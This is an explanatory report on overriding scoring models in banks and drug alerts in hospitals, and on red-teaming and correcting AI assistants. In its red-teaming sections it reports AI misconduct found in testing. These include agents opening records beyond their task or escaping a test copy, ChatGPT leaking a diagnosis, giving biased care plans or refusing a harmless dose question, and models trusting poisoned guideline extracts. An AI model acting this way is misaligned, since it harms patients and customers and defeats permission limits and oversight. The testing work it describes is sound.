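| Policy | A special rule made by management | The bank refuses anyone who was recently bankrupt, whatever their score |
| Informational | Facts that the model lacks | The applicant keeps large deposits at the bank |
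| Intuitive | "Gut feeling" | The underwriter doesn't trust the applicant's business plan |

The OCC asked banks to set a maximum override rate, decide who could override a score and when, record the reason each time, and track how the loans performed. Banks were to phase out any kind of override that had not proved effective. Some banks made their override figures look better by sending everyone who scored between 190 and 210 to an analyst and leaving those decisions out. The OCC objected and wanted them to treat 210 as the threshold, so that approving someone at 200 would count as an override.

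The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, warns in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter written in 2007, that a bank with very many overrides might as well have no threshold. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, advises lenders in *Model Management Best Practices* to avoid vague reason codes such as "miscellaneous" and to consider what level of authority an override needs. Many lenders require a second person to approve each override, which makes it harder to do favours, but a manager who signs 50 a day may not read them.

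Overrides can also bring discrimination back into a system whose model ignores race. To check for this, OCC examiners could compare white applicants whom staff had approved despite low scores with black applicants who had similar scores but were refused. If the refused applicants were equally qualified, that was a sign of discrimination. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* raises the same concern about lenders that review refused applications again without clear, consistent rules.

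The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance on 17 April 2026, when it and the other federal bank regulators issued new model risk guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text omits its 2011 predecessor's detailed discussion of override analysis. Discrimination in lending is still illegal, and the agencies did not withdraw the FDIC's chapter. But examiners have lost a text that told them exactly how to count overrides and which applicants to compare.

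### Judging the approvals

Suppose the model predicted that 56 (14%) of the 400 borrowers approved through low-side overrides would default, but only 36 (9%) did. If borrowers default independently, the total would rarely differ from an accurate prediction by more than about 14 by chance, so the staff probably had useful information that the model didn't use.

Overrides can lose money even when fewer loans default than the model forecast. With the earlier figures of £400 gained on a repaid loan and £3,600 lost on a default, the 400 loans earned an average of £40 each at a 9% default rate, or £16,000 in total. At 14%, they would have lost £64,000. At 12%, the staff would still have beaten the model's forecast, but the bank would have lost an average of £80 a loan.

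Reason codes show where the gain came from. In this invented breakdown, one type of override earned all of it.

| Type | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 220 | 31 | 13 | +£36,000 |
| Policy | 100 | 14 | 12 | −£8,000 |
| Intuitive | 80 | 11 | 11 | −£12,000 |
| Total | 400 | 56 | 36 | +£16,000 |

The bank might reasonably stop intuitive overrides, although 80 loans are too few to be sure, because three fewer defaults would have eliminated the loss.

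The 9% may also be explained by the model overestimating the risk for everyone with these scores, in which case choosing applicants at random would have worked just as well. To find out, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants with the same scores. If 14% of the random sample default and 9% of the staff's choices do, the staff are choosing well. The bank should also record the loan terms, because giving a risky applicant a smaller loan may itself lower the risk.

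### Refusals that leave no outcome

The 300 high-side overrides are much harder to judge, because the bank's records look the same whether the staff were right or wrong. Suppose the model estimated these applicants' average risk at 7% and the staff thought it was higher. If the true figure was 12%, each refusal saved the bank £80 on average, but if it was 7%, each refusal cost the bank £120 on average and the staff turned away 279 people who would have repaid.

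This also gives staff a reason to be too cautious. When an underwriter wrongly approves someone, the default appears in the records under her name, but nobody can trace a wrongful refusal to her.

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the refused applicants anyway. FICO suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of these applicants and see how the loans perform. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes lenders that briefly approved everyone but gave low credit limits to applicants they would normally have refused. The FDIC considers such lending too expensive and potentially harmful if the only purpose is to improve a model. It describes the usual alternative, reject inference, in which analysts make assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. That can help when building a model, but it can't show whether staff were right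 to override a model, because the answer depends on the assumptions.

A bank can also compare staff who override at different rates, if it assigns applications to them at random. For example, a lenient team and a strict team might each receive 10,000 applicants who passed the threshold.

| | Lenient team | Strict team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,500 | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| Defaulted | 620 | 500 | 120 |

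The strict team refused 1,000 more people and had 120 fewer defaults, so about 12% of those extra people would have defaulted. That is above the 10% limit, so the strict team was right to refuse them. This reasoning assumes that the strict team would also refuse anyone the lenient team refuses. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 20,000 applicants, the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

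### What happened when lenders used their discretion

The strongest case against human discretion comes from car loans. In the randomised experiment reported in *Rise of the Machines*, algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was wider where underwriters' own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. However, the experiment compared people with software, and results may differ when people correct software's decisions.

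Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to an override with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use a scoring service to decide how much credit to allow. A randomly chosen half got a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more than those of the other companies' customers. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private businesses with neither public accounts nor a social media presence, about which the model had little information. For other customers, the slider made no clear difference.

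When companies were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more future orders. They may have done this deliberately, even though it would count as a mistake under a model that predicts late payment.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The AI recommended an amount, an interest rate and a term, and the officer could change all three.

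| Average | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Estimated profit (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The officers raised profit as a share of the money lent by only 0.2 percentage points on average, and they made about 43% of the loans less profitable. They did better when their notes recorded facts such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when the borrower came from their home town, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These signs of a conflict of interest were associated with a drop in profit of roughly 0.6 to 1 percentage point.

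These profit figures depend on the doubtful assumption that the same borrowers would have defaulted on the AI's terms, which the researchers made because nobody knows what would have happened. In a published discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Miao Liu of Boston College objects that this hides the worst overrides. If an officer lends someone too much and she defaults as a result, the researchers assume she would have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan as well.

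In the microloan experiment by Wang and colleagues, staff and an algorithm together did better than either alone. Tian Lu told Arizona State University that showing the staff the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements with it more accurate, but not much more frequent.

These studies support overrides based on a fact the model lacks, but give little support to those in which staff reinterpret the model's own data. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* helps explain why. A machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at using hard data such as cash flows, but officers used striking figures as warning signs to decide what to ask the borrower about. If an applicant's income drops suddenly, it is useful for the underwriter to phone and ask about it, but probably not to simply trust her own estimate over the model's.

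Good field experiments on overrides in insurance are hard to find, so an insurer that lets staff change a premium or a claim decision has to rely mostly on evidence from lending.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Even when overrides are profitable overall, staff may be more lenient with some groups. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) examined confidential data on American mortgage applications, including recommendations from underwriting software that does not consider race. The software was less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the property. Such measurable risks explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. At least part of that remainder was due to risks recorded in data available to the software but not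 to the researchers. Lenders' discretion therefore seems to add little to the gap on average, though a few lenders could still discriminate a great deal.

Bias can also favour a group that people might expect it to harm. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied an Asian microlender whose staff decided on loans without AI. The lender had approved every applicant for a time, so the researchers could estimate how refused applicants would have behaved as borrowers. Staff favoured women, partly because of beliefs about how women repay and partly from simple preference. The effect of the beliefs faded as staff saw how individual borrowers repaid, but the preference did not. In simulations, removing either bias raised the lender's profits.

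*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of British law, warns about systems that flag a model's uncertain predictions and ask a person to take extra care. Models are often less certain about people from groups with little past data, so those people are flagged more often. If a flag makes a lender refuse someone the model would have approved, the safeguard harms the people it was meant to protect. This could also amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The paper also claims that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups, but the research it cites, by Angelova and colleagues, studied judges' bail decisions and is only weak evidence about lenders.

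### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospital software checks prescriptions and interrupts the doctor if, for example, two drugs may interact. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%.

Doctors sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision rather than because they disagree with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* looked at an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some of them may then have forgotten about the decision.

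Some overrides follow a clear logic. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but about 4% of the alerts for other patients. They presumably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, which is sensible but not always safe.

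Several research teams have had experts check whether overrides were justified. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode just over half of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, but the figure ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) found that 82% of overrides were appropriate. Actual or potential harm followed about 16 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 3 of every 100 appropriate ones. A 2020 review by Poly and colleagues found that the appropriate share ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. A hospital therefore can't tell from its override rate alone whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are useless.

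Often the alerts are at fault. At one large academic hospital in the 2025 review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four that mattered. The hospital redesigned the system to give 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it more readily. If the hospital removed only trivial alerts, a doctor would now see the same four among 12. But the redesign might also have removed some important warnings, so the hospital would have to count injuries from drugs as well as accepted alerts.

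A very high override rate can also help staff find broken alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder, meant for checking a new inpatient's medicines, that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another alert warned nurses of suicide risk based on an old diagnosis, such as depression, but gave them no action to take.

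Hospitals can also make serious alerts harder to ignore. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The 97% reflects how firm the system was, not whether doctors agreed with it. More than 52,000 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions, so the hospital could probably have switched most of the reminders off.

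Hospitals and banks are missing data on different outcomes. If a doctor overrides a warning and prescribes the drug, the hospital can see whether the patient is harmed, but if she accepts the warning and chooses another drug, nobody learns whether the first would have been safe.

### Letting people adjust the answer a little

Some designers allow small overrides to stop people from rejecting the software altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. In experiments published in 2018, they asked people to predict students' maths test scores. Participants could earn more for accurate predictions, and had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model they knew was imperfect.

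When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, about a third chose to use the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, about three-quarters did. In a second experiment, a limit of 2 points persuaded almost as many people to use the model as a limit of 10. People seemed to want some control but not to mind how little. Those who could make adjustments also earned more, because they used the model more often and the limits kept them from making its forecasts much worse.

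A bank could copy this by letting underwriters move a risk estimate by up to 3 percentage points. An underwriter could then approve an applicant at 12% but not one at 17%. This would limit favours and bad guesses, but it would also stop an underwriter from approving an applicant after finding that her 17% estimate was based on someone else's missed payments. The bank would need a separate procedure for factual errors.

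Later tests in real businesses had mixed results. Kawaguchi (2021) found that workers who chose the products for drinks machines followed an algorithm's advice more when it took their own sales forecasts into account. Costello and colleagues found that companies with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations than those without it. This may be because the companies already relied on their scoring service, and the slider gave them an easier way to depart from it. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, could ignore the model entirely, so a little control may have kept them using it.

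Letting people make small adjustments to a model's output also makes them more willing to accept a bad model. In Dietvorst's experiments the model outperformed the participants, so using it more improved their results. But if a hospital's software has started to fail, being able to change its result by 2 points could make doctors comfortable with it when they should be wary.

### What a model can learn from override logs

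An override log records the model's output, the person's decision, the reason for it and, if possible, the outcome. If 60 of a bank's successful overrides mention missed payments during a hospital stay, the developers can look for a way to include illness in the data. The log also shows whether overrides tend to go in one direction. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) suggests that when staff mostly move borrowers into worse grades, the bank should check whether the model is underestimating defaults.

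However, simply adding the logged outcomes to the model's training data can do damage. The 400 low-side borrowers defaulted at a rate of 9%, so the model may learn that people with such scores are fairly safe. The bank would then approve thousands of similar applicants who have neither large deposits nor a good explanation for their missed payments, and perhaps 14% of them would default. To avoid this, the developer has to include the reason for each override as well as the result.

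A model can also learn to imitate the staff. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) models how loan officers adjusted a scorecard's ratings on a scale from 1 to 15, and by design leaves out whether the loans defaulted. This is a good way to study loan officers, but a bank that used such a model to make decisions would automate their habits, including any tendency to mark down borrowers from a certain neighbourhood. Deleting race or sex from the data would not solve this, because other facts, such as an address, can stand in for them.

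Training a model on repayments instead of staff decisions helps, but repayment data exist only for applicants whom staff approved. Hu and colleagues found that machine-learning models reduced the gender bias in staff decisions, and that removing the bias from the training data helped further.

Hospitals have the same problem when they use the log to decide which alerts to switch off. Doctors in the Nanji study overrode most of the kidney-dose alerts, and reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Software trained to hide the alerts doctors usually dismiss would have hidden some of the most valuable warnings. Evidence that doesn't depend on whether the doctor overrode the alert is safer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses such evidence for allergy alerts, namely signs in the records that the patient has tolerated the drug.

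### The data that would settle it

To judge its high-side overrides, a bank could let most of them stand and have a computer pick about 240 at random to approve. That would usually be enough to tell a true default rate of 12% from the 7% the model predicted. Some of these borrowers would default, so the bank should keep the loans small. To check whether staff treat two ethnic groups equally well, the bank would need about 240 such loans for each group. It would also need the random sample of low-scoring applicants described above, to separate the staff's knowledge from the model's errors.

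Hospitals could randomly assign some wards a shorter list of alerts and compare how often drugs injure patients. These injuries are rare, so the trial would have to include many wards. Pharmacists could also judge a sample of alerts without knowing which ones the doctor had overridden. The sample would include accepted alerts, since doctors may also accept bad advice.

Chinese privacy rules bar the lender in the study by Chen and colleagues from keeping information about applications it rejects, so nobody can check its officers' refusals. Liu suggests that the researchers at least report the share of applicants whom the AI approved but an officer refused, broken down by month and by officer. If the share was under 5%, he would worry little about the missing cases, but at 20–30% he would want much more caution in any conclusions about what makes an officer's judgement valuable.

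## Does red-teaming find failures before patients and customers do?

Red-teaming is meant to find mistakes while only testers are exposed to them, whereas an override corrects one mistake after the software has made it. Red-teamers try to make a system fail by choosing cases they expect it to get wrong. Validation, by contrast, estimates how often the system is right on typical cases. Red-teamers work mostly on generative models and AI agents, which can fail in many more ways than a model that only produces a score.

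### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer patients' website messages and book their appointments. Its red team starts by listing the harms that would matter most. The assistant might tell someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until Monday, give worse advice to people who write in poor English, reveal one patient's test results to another, or cancel an appointment nobody asked it to cancel. A bank's list might start with the assistant recommending a loan the customer can't afford.

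The hospital then recruits testers. A programmer may not notice that a fluent reply about chest pain leaves out the advice to call an ambulance, and a nurse may not know how much a small change in wording can affect a language model. The workshop described in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) therefore had at least one clinician and one computer specialist at every table.

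The testers write plausible scenarios and note what a safe answer would contain before they run them. *The PIEE Cycle*, a guide to red-teaming for clinical use, gives the example of a surgeon who tells the chatbot that a patient can have her nose operation because her diabetes seems to be under control. Her blood test shows that it isn't, so a safe answer has to contradict the surgeon.

A model's error rate can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* reports a test of 80 invented cases, each framed for a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist. The patient version had the highest rate of dangerous errors, mainly because the model failed to recognise urgent cases. If all the hospital's testers write like doctors, they may miss the errors most likely to reach patients.

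Reviewers then grade each failure by severity. The hospital should decide in advance what each grade means for the release.

| Grade | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Tells a patient with signs of a heart attack to wait | No release until developers fix it and it passes new tests |
| Moderate | Leaves out a warning that a medicine causes drowsiness | Developers fix it, or staff check all answers about medicines |
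| Minor | Gives a long answer to a simple question | Developers fix it after release |

Depending on the fault, developers can rewrite the assistant's instructions, retrain the model or remove its permission to cancel appointments. Retraining can be a large job. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, developers wrote about 10,000 adversarial queries in Chinese and used them in training so that the model would better recognise and refuse unsafe requests. If no quick fix exists, the Financial Stability Board suggests temporary measures such as closer human oversight or limiting the system to lower-risk work.

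Retesting needs scenarios that the developers haven't seen. If the red team has 100 scenarios that cause failures, it could give the developers 60 and keep 40. If the revised system passes all 60 but still fails 25 of the other 40, the revision has fixed the examples but not the underlying fault. The team should also rerun scenarios the system used to pass, because fixing one fault can cause another.

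Finally, a manager who did not build the system decides whether to release it. She can also approve a limited release, such as letting the assistant draft replies that a nurse checks and sends.

### Wrong advice, unfair treatment, leaks and unauthorised actions

Testers have to look for these failures in different ways.

| Failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Send a case for which experts have agreed on a safe answer | The reply omits a vital step or recommends something harmful |
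| Unfair treatment | Send the same case repeatedly, changing only the person's race, sex or age | The advice changes without a medical or financial reason |
| Data leak | Load the records of invented people and ask for details the user has no right to see | Any of those details appear in the reply |
| Unauthorised action | Give an agent a task in a copy of the real system | The log shows an attempt to exceed its permissions |

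A tester who reads one answer at a time will miss most unfair treatment, because each answer can look reasonable by itself. A language model's replies also vary from run to run, so the tester has to send each version of a case many times before attributing a difference to the patient's race.

An agent's log is more useful than its reply. An agent may report that it has settled a complaint when the log shows that it also opened a hundred other customers' records. The Financial Stability Board suggests also testing how agents interact with each other, before and after release. Such tests need a well-isolated copy of the system, or the agent may escape, as OpenAI's did in July.

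Agents can also go wrong by trusting a bad source. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 hospital cases. For each case, a model had to choose between a real extract from a clinical guideline and a copy with one falsified detail. The models chose the falsified copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. When the change was especially dangerous, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy warning, they chose it 54–62% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The experiment measures what happens after a hospital has already failed to protect its guidelines from tampering.

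### What clinicians and engineers found in ChatGPT

The workshop study by Chang and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* is a good example of red-teaming by people. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts that a doctor might realistically use. The organisers ruled out artificial commands, such as telling the chatbot it was a racist doctor. They ran the prompts on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and on the newer GPT-4o in September 2024. Two medically trained reviewers judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

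| Version | Inappropriate answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% |
| All 1,504 answers | 20.1% |

About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors, and a third showed bias. Nearly a quarter could have harmed a patient who followed them, and a tenth breached privacy. Some answers had more than one of these faults.

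Many of the errors were hard to spot. The chatbot cited real articles that didn't support its claims. One patient's notes listed a caesarean section, but the chatbot said she had never been pregnant. Its treatment plans after a fall included pain relief for white patients but not for Black patients. The chatbot said it was unacceptable to leave a patient's medical details in a public place, but it wrote a letter containing a patient's diagnosis when testers asked for one to leave in his office lobby. The reviewers also marked down excessive caution, such as refusing to give the dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old.

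The newer versions did better than GPT-3.5 overall, but at least one of them answered inappropriately on 81 prompts (21.5%) that GPT-3.5 had handled properly. Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Even so, a hospital couldn't assume that an upgrade would be safer for every task. All four versions answered inappropriately on only 12 prompts.

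The participants were trying to cause bad answers, so the 20.1% doesn't measure how often doctors got them in ordinary use. It was only slightly above the 17–18% that Chang and colleagues cite from earlier studies of everyday tasks, such as replying to patients. Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date, but testers can still use the prompts to see what kinds of faults to look for.

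### Automated red-teaming

Writing 376 prompts took 80 people. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used software instead. For each model, they took 100 medical exam questions that the model had answered correctly. An attacking program then altered each question over up to five rounds, choosing each change based on the model's last answer. For example, it might add an irrelevant story, a misleading hint or an impossible measurement.

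On average, the models ended up wrong on 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, still failed on 69%. The six best models also failed about 76% of the time on more realistic health questions. In the tests for bias, misleading cues changed the models' recommendations in 81% of cases.

These figures partly measure the attacker's persistence. If a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect close to 94% of its patients to get wrong answers. But a worried patient may also ask the same question five times, adding irrelevant details.

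*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) shows why a good average can mislead. Three clinicians wrote scenarios, many with missing or contradictory details, and the researchers tested 11 models on 690 of them. Average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-4o averaged 0.95 and never scored below 0.47. A hospital that compared only averages would prefer Claude Opus 4.1 and overlook its zero score. But a single zero in 690 scenarios could be bad luck, so the hospital should count all the severe failures before choosing.

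GPT-5 graded the answers first, and clinicians then checked about a tenth of them, including all the high-risk ones. GPT-5's grades were often too high when a sympathetic reply to someone with chest pain or suicidal thoughts left out a vital safety step. If the hospital in the earlier example used only software to grade its tests, it could miss the failures it most wanted to find.

The ranking of the models warrants caution because GPT-5, which came second, helped judge the contest, and all the researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI.

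### Tests of financial assistants

Much of the published red-teaming in finance tests whether an assistant will help someone break the law. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) introduces FinRisk-Bench, a set of test prompts covering tax evasion, money laundering, insider trading, market manipulation, fraud and ways around regulation. The researchers took 240 prompts from general safety tests and generated others with GPT-4o. Three experts in financial regulation checked the generated prompts for realism.

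*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) describes a finance model that its developers tested in nine categories, including disinformation and disguised wording, which are problems for any chatbot. They paired each malicious request with a description of the safe response. They concluded that filtering harmful material out of the training data was not enough to make a model safe.

Newer work is closer to what a bank needs. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) presents CNFinBench, which tests a model's autonomy and integrity in finance as well as its expertise. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) covers how to score failures by the harm they could do. This matters because two assistants might each fail ten tests out of 500, one by repeating public facts about tax evasion and the other by giving a criminal detailed help.

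A bank can't learn from any of this how its assistant will treat an honest customer who is in trouble. It would have to write tests for this itself. In one, a customer might ask for a bigger overdraft and mention in passing that he has lost his job. An assistant that explained how to apply without addressing the job loss would fail.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has tried another way to find faults early. In AI Live Testing, firms try out AI systems with help from the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials take place in a controlled live market with real customers.

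The FCA (2025) planned to start work in October 2025 with a first group of firms that included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to the FCA (2026), eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year. Their systems include investment support for customers, explanations of credit scores, checks for money laundering and agents that make payments.

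This is a pilot rather than red-teaming, because the customers aren't trying to make anything fail. Unlike a red team, it can show how often ordinary faults occur in ordinary use. But some customers will experience those faults, so the firm has to keep the trial small and correct mistakes. A small trial will also miss rare problems. With 2,000 customers, a fault that affects one in 200 would show up about ten times, while a fault that affects one in 20,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing. The FCA also selected the participating firms from those that applied, so they are probably more careful than the average firm.

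The FCA drew on the trials for the examples of good and poor practice that it published in October. The guidance concentrates on the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins advises firms to prepare for closer supervision. Its summary doesn't mention a standard test, although the law firm Freshfields reports that many respondents to the FCA's plans wanted industry-wide benchmarks, and that others wanted priority for systems that approve credit or give financial advice.

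### What a clean result shows

Suppose the hospital draws 300 real messages at random and its assistant answers all of them safely. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 safe answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

After *n* random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound *p* on the failure rate satisfies:

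(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Random tests without a failure | Upper bound | Failures still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Clinicians would need 2,500 hours to grade 30,000 answers at five minutes each, and 100 failures in a million answers would still be too many if each could kill someone. Testing alone can't rule out very rare disasters, so the hospital also needs protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a fixed rule that sends any message mentioning chest pain to a nurse.

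Even these bounds apply only to random samples, but testers choose red-team scenarios because they are hard. In the next example, the testers ran 100 scenarios for each of three kinds of message.

| Kind of message | Share of real messages | Failures in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 90% | 0 |
| Medicines | 9% | 3 |
| Possible emergencies | 1% | 10 |

The assistant failed 13 of 300 tests, or 4.3%. Weighting each kind of message by its share of real use gives a failure rate of 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 10%, or 0.37%, which would mean 3,700 failures in a million messages. The assistant passed all 100 tests on appointments, but its true failure rate on them could still be as high as 3%, which would add another 27,000 failures.

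The weighted figure also assumes that the 100 scenarios of each kind resemble real messages of that kind. The figure is too high if the testers made the scenarios harder than usual, and may be too low if they forgot something common, such as messages written by a patient's daughter. The hospital would learn more from the ten failed emergencies than from any of these percentages, because developers can read those ten conversations and fix what went wrong.

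### Why people disagree about red-teaming

Supporters say red-teaming finds harms that accuracy figures don't show. A model can average 97% and still fail completely in one dangerous case, and no average would have revealed the missing pain relief for Black patients. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, includes seven studies that used red-teaming and describes it as particularly valuable for finding new kinds of failure that other methods might miss.

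Critics reply that red-teaming has no agreed standard. In a 2024 paper subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues found that exercises differed in their purpose, methods and the decisions they led to. They warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to theatre. The medical results support the criticism about standards. GPT-4o gave inappropriate answers to a fifth of the prompts from the ChatGPT workshop, yet it averaged 0.95 out of 1 in the tests by Feier and colleagues. Without a common standard, a company can choose an easy test and advertise the result. Chang and colleagues point out that companies don't have to publish what their own red teams find.

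Results also go out of date. If a provider updates the model behind a hospital's assistant, last month's results describe software the hospital no longer uses. Supporters would rerun the same scenarios before the hospital approves an update, much as Chang and colleagues reran theirs on GPT-4o. This works less well once the scenarios are public, because developers may train their models on them. Software that generates new attacks each time avoids that problem but makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

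Although these criticisms are good reasons to distrust a certificate that a system has passed, they give little reason to skip red-teaming. A hospital that finds its assistant overlooking emergencies can fix the fault even if other hospitals grade their tests differently.

### Comparing red-team findings with later incidents

It is harder to say whether red teams find the failures that patients and customers would otherwise have encountered. Chang and colleagues ask how closely the harms they found match real use, but don't answer the question. Feier and colleagues tested models in isolation, so they had no later incidents to compare with their findings.

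A hospital could seal its red team's list of failures and, a year later, ask clinicians who haven't seen it to classify every incident. If 35 of 50 incidents were of a kind on the list, the red team would have foreseen 70% of them. But this score would fall as the hospital fixed the faults on the list, and would reach zero if it fixed them all, because only unforeseen incidents would remain. The hospital could therefore also run the unfixed version of the AI on copies of real messages, without sending its answers, and count how often the known faults would have occurred.

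A quicker check is to have two teams test the same system separately. Suppose one finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so its 30 may be about half of all the faults, or 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because two teams of doctors and engineers are likely to overlook the same things.

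The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027. Because the trials involve real customers, it could supply some of the missing evidence if it records which faults the firms had already found themselves and which they learned about from customers.

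## Can a running system be corrected or stopped in time?

Some faults get past the validators and the red team, so an organisation also needs ways to correct or stop a system that is already making decisions. It may have months to correct a credit model that has become slightly too lenient, but only minutes to stop an AI agent that is paying the wrong people.

### From a moved threshold to a full shutdown

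Few laws specify who may order which change. The table suggests how a bank or hospital could divide this authority, with steps listed from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough and assume that staff have already prepared each step.

| Adjustment | Who may order it | Time needed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The manager responsible for the model, within limits set by the board | Minutes to hours | It reduces one kind of error and adds the other |
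| Add an overlay or rule | The same manager, with the risk department's agreement | Hours to days | It may treat one group unfairly, or outlast its purpose |
| Narrow the permitted use | The accountable executive or the hospital's AI committee | Hours to days | Staff may not have time for the extra cases |
| Return to an earlier version | The technical lead on duty, under an agreed plan | Minutes to a day | Old faults return, and newer data or software may not fit |
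| Retrain | The manager and independent validators, or the provider of a bought-in model | Weeks to months | The new model may fail on cases the old one got right |
| Switch to the fallback | The operations manager or senior clinician on duty | Minutes to start, days to clear a backlog | Decisions slow down, and staff may be out of practice |
| Shut down | Named staff on duty, or an automatic limit | Seconds to minutes | Tasks remain half finished, and the service may stop |

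Moving the threshold affects everyone near the cut-off. An overlay, which British bank supervisors call a post-model adjustment, can be more selective. It is a documented adjustment to a model's output that does not change the model.

Suppose a bank's borrowers default at a rate of 11% when its model predicts 7%. If the model's other predictions are too low by the same proportion, the bank can multiply each one by 11 ÷ 7, or about 1.57, until it has a better model. For approvals alone, lowering the maximum predicted default risk it accepts from 10% to about 6.4% would have the same effect. But multiplying the predictions also corrects the figures that the bank uses to set interest rates and reserves. If only tenants are defaulting more often, because rents have risen, the bank can adjust only their scores. It should first check whether this would mainly affect one ethnic group.

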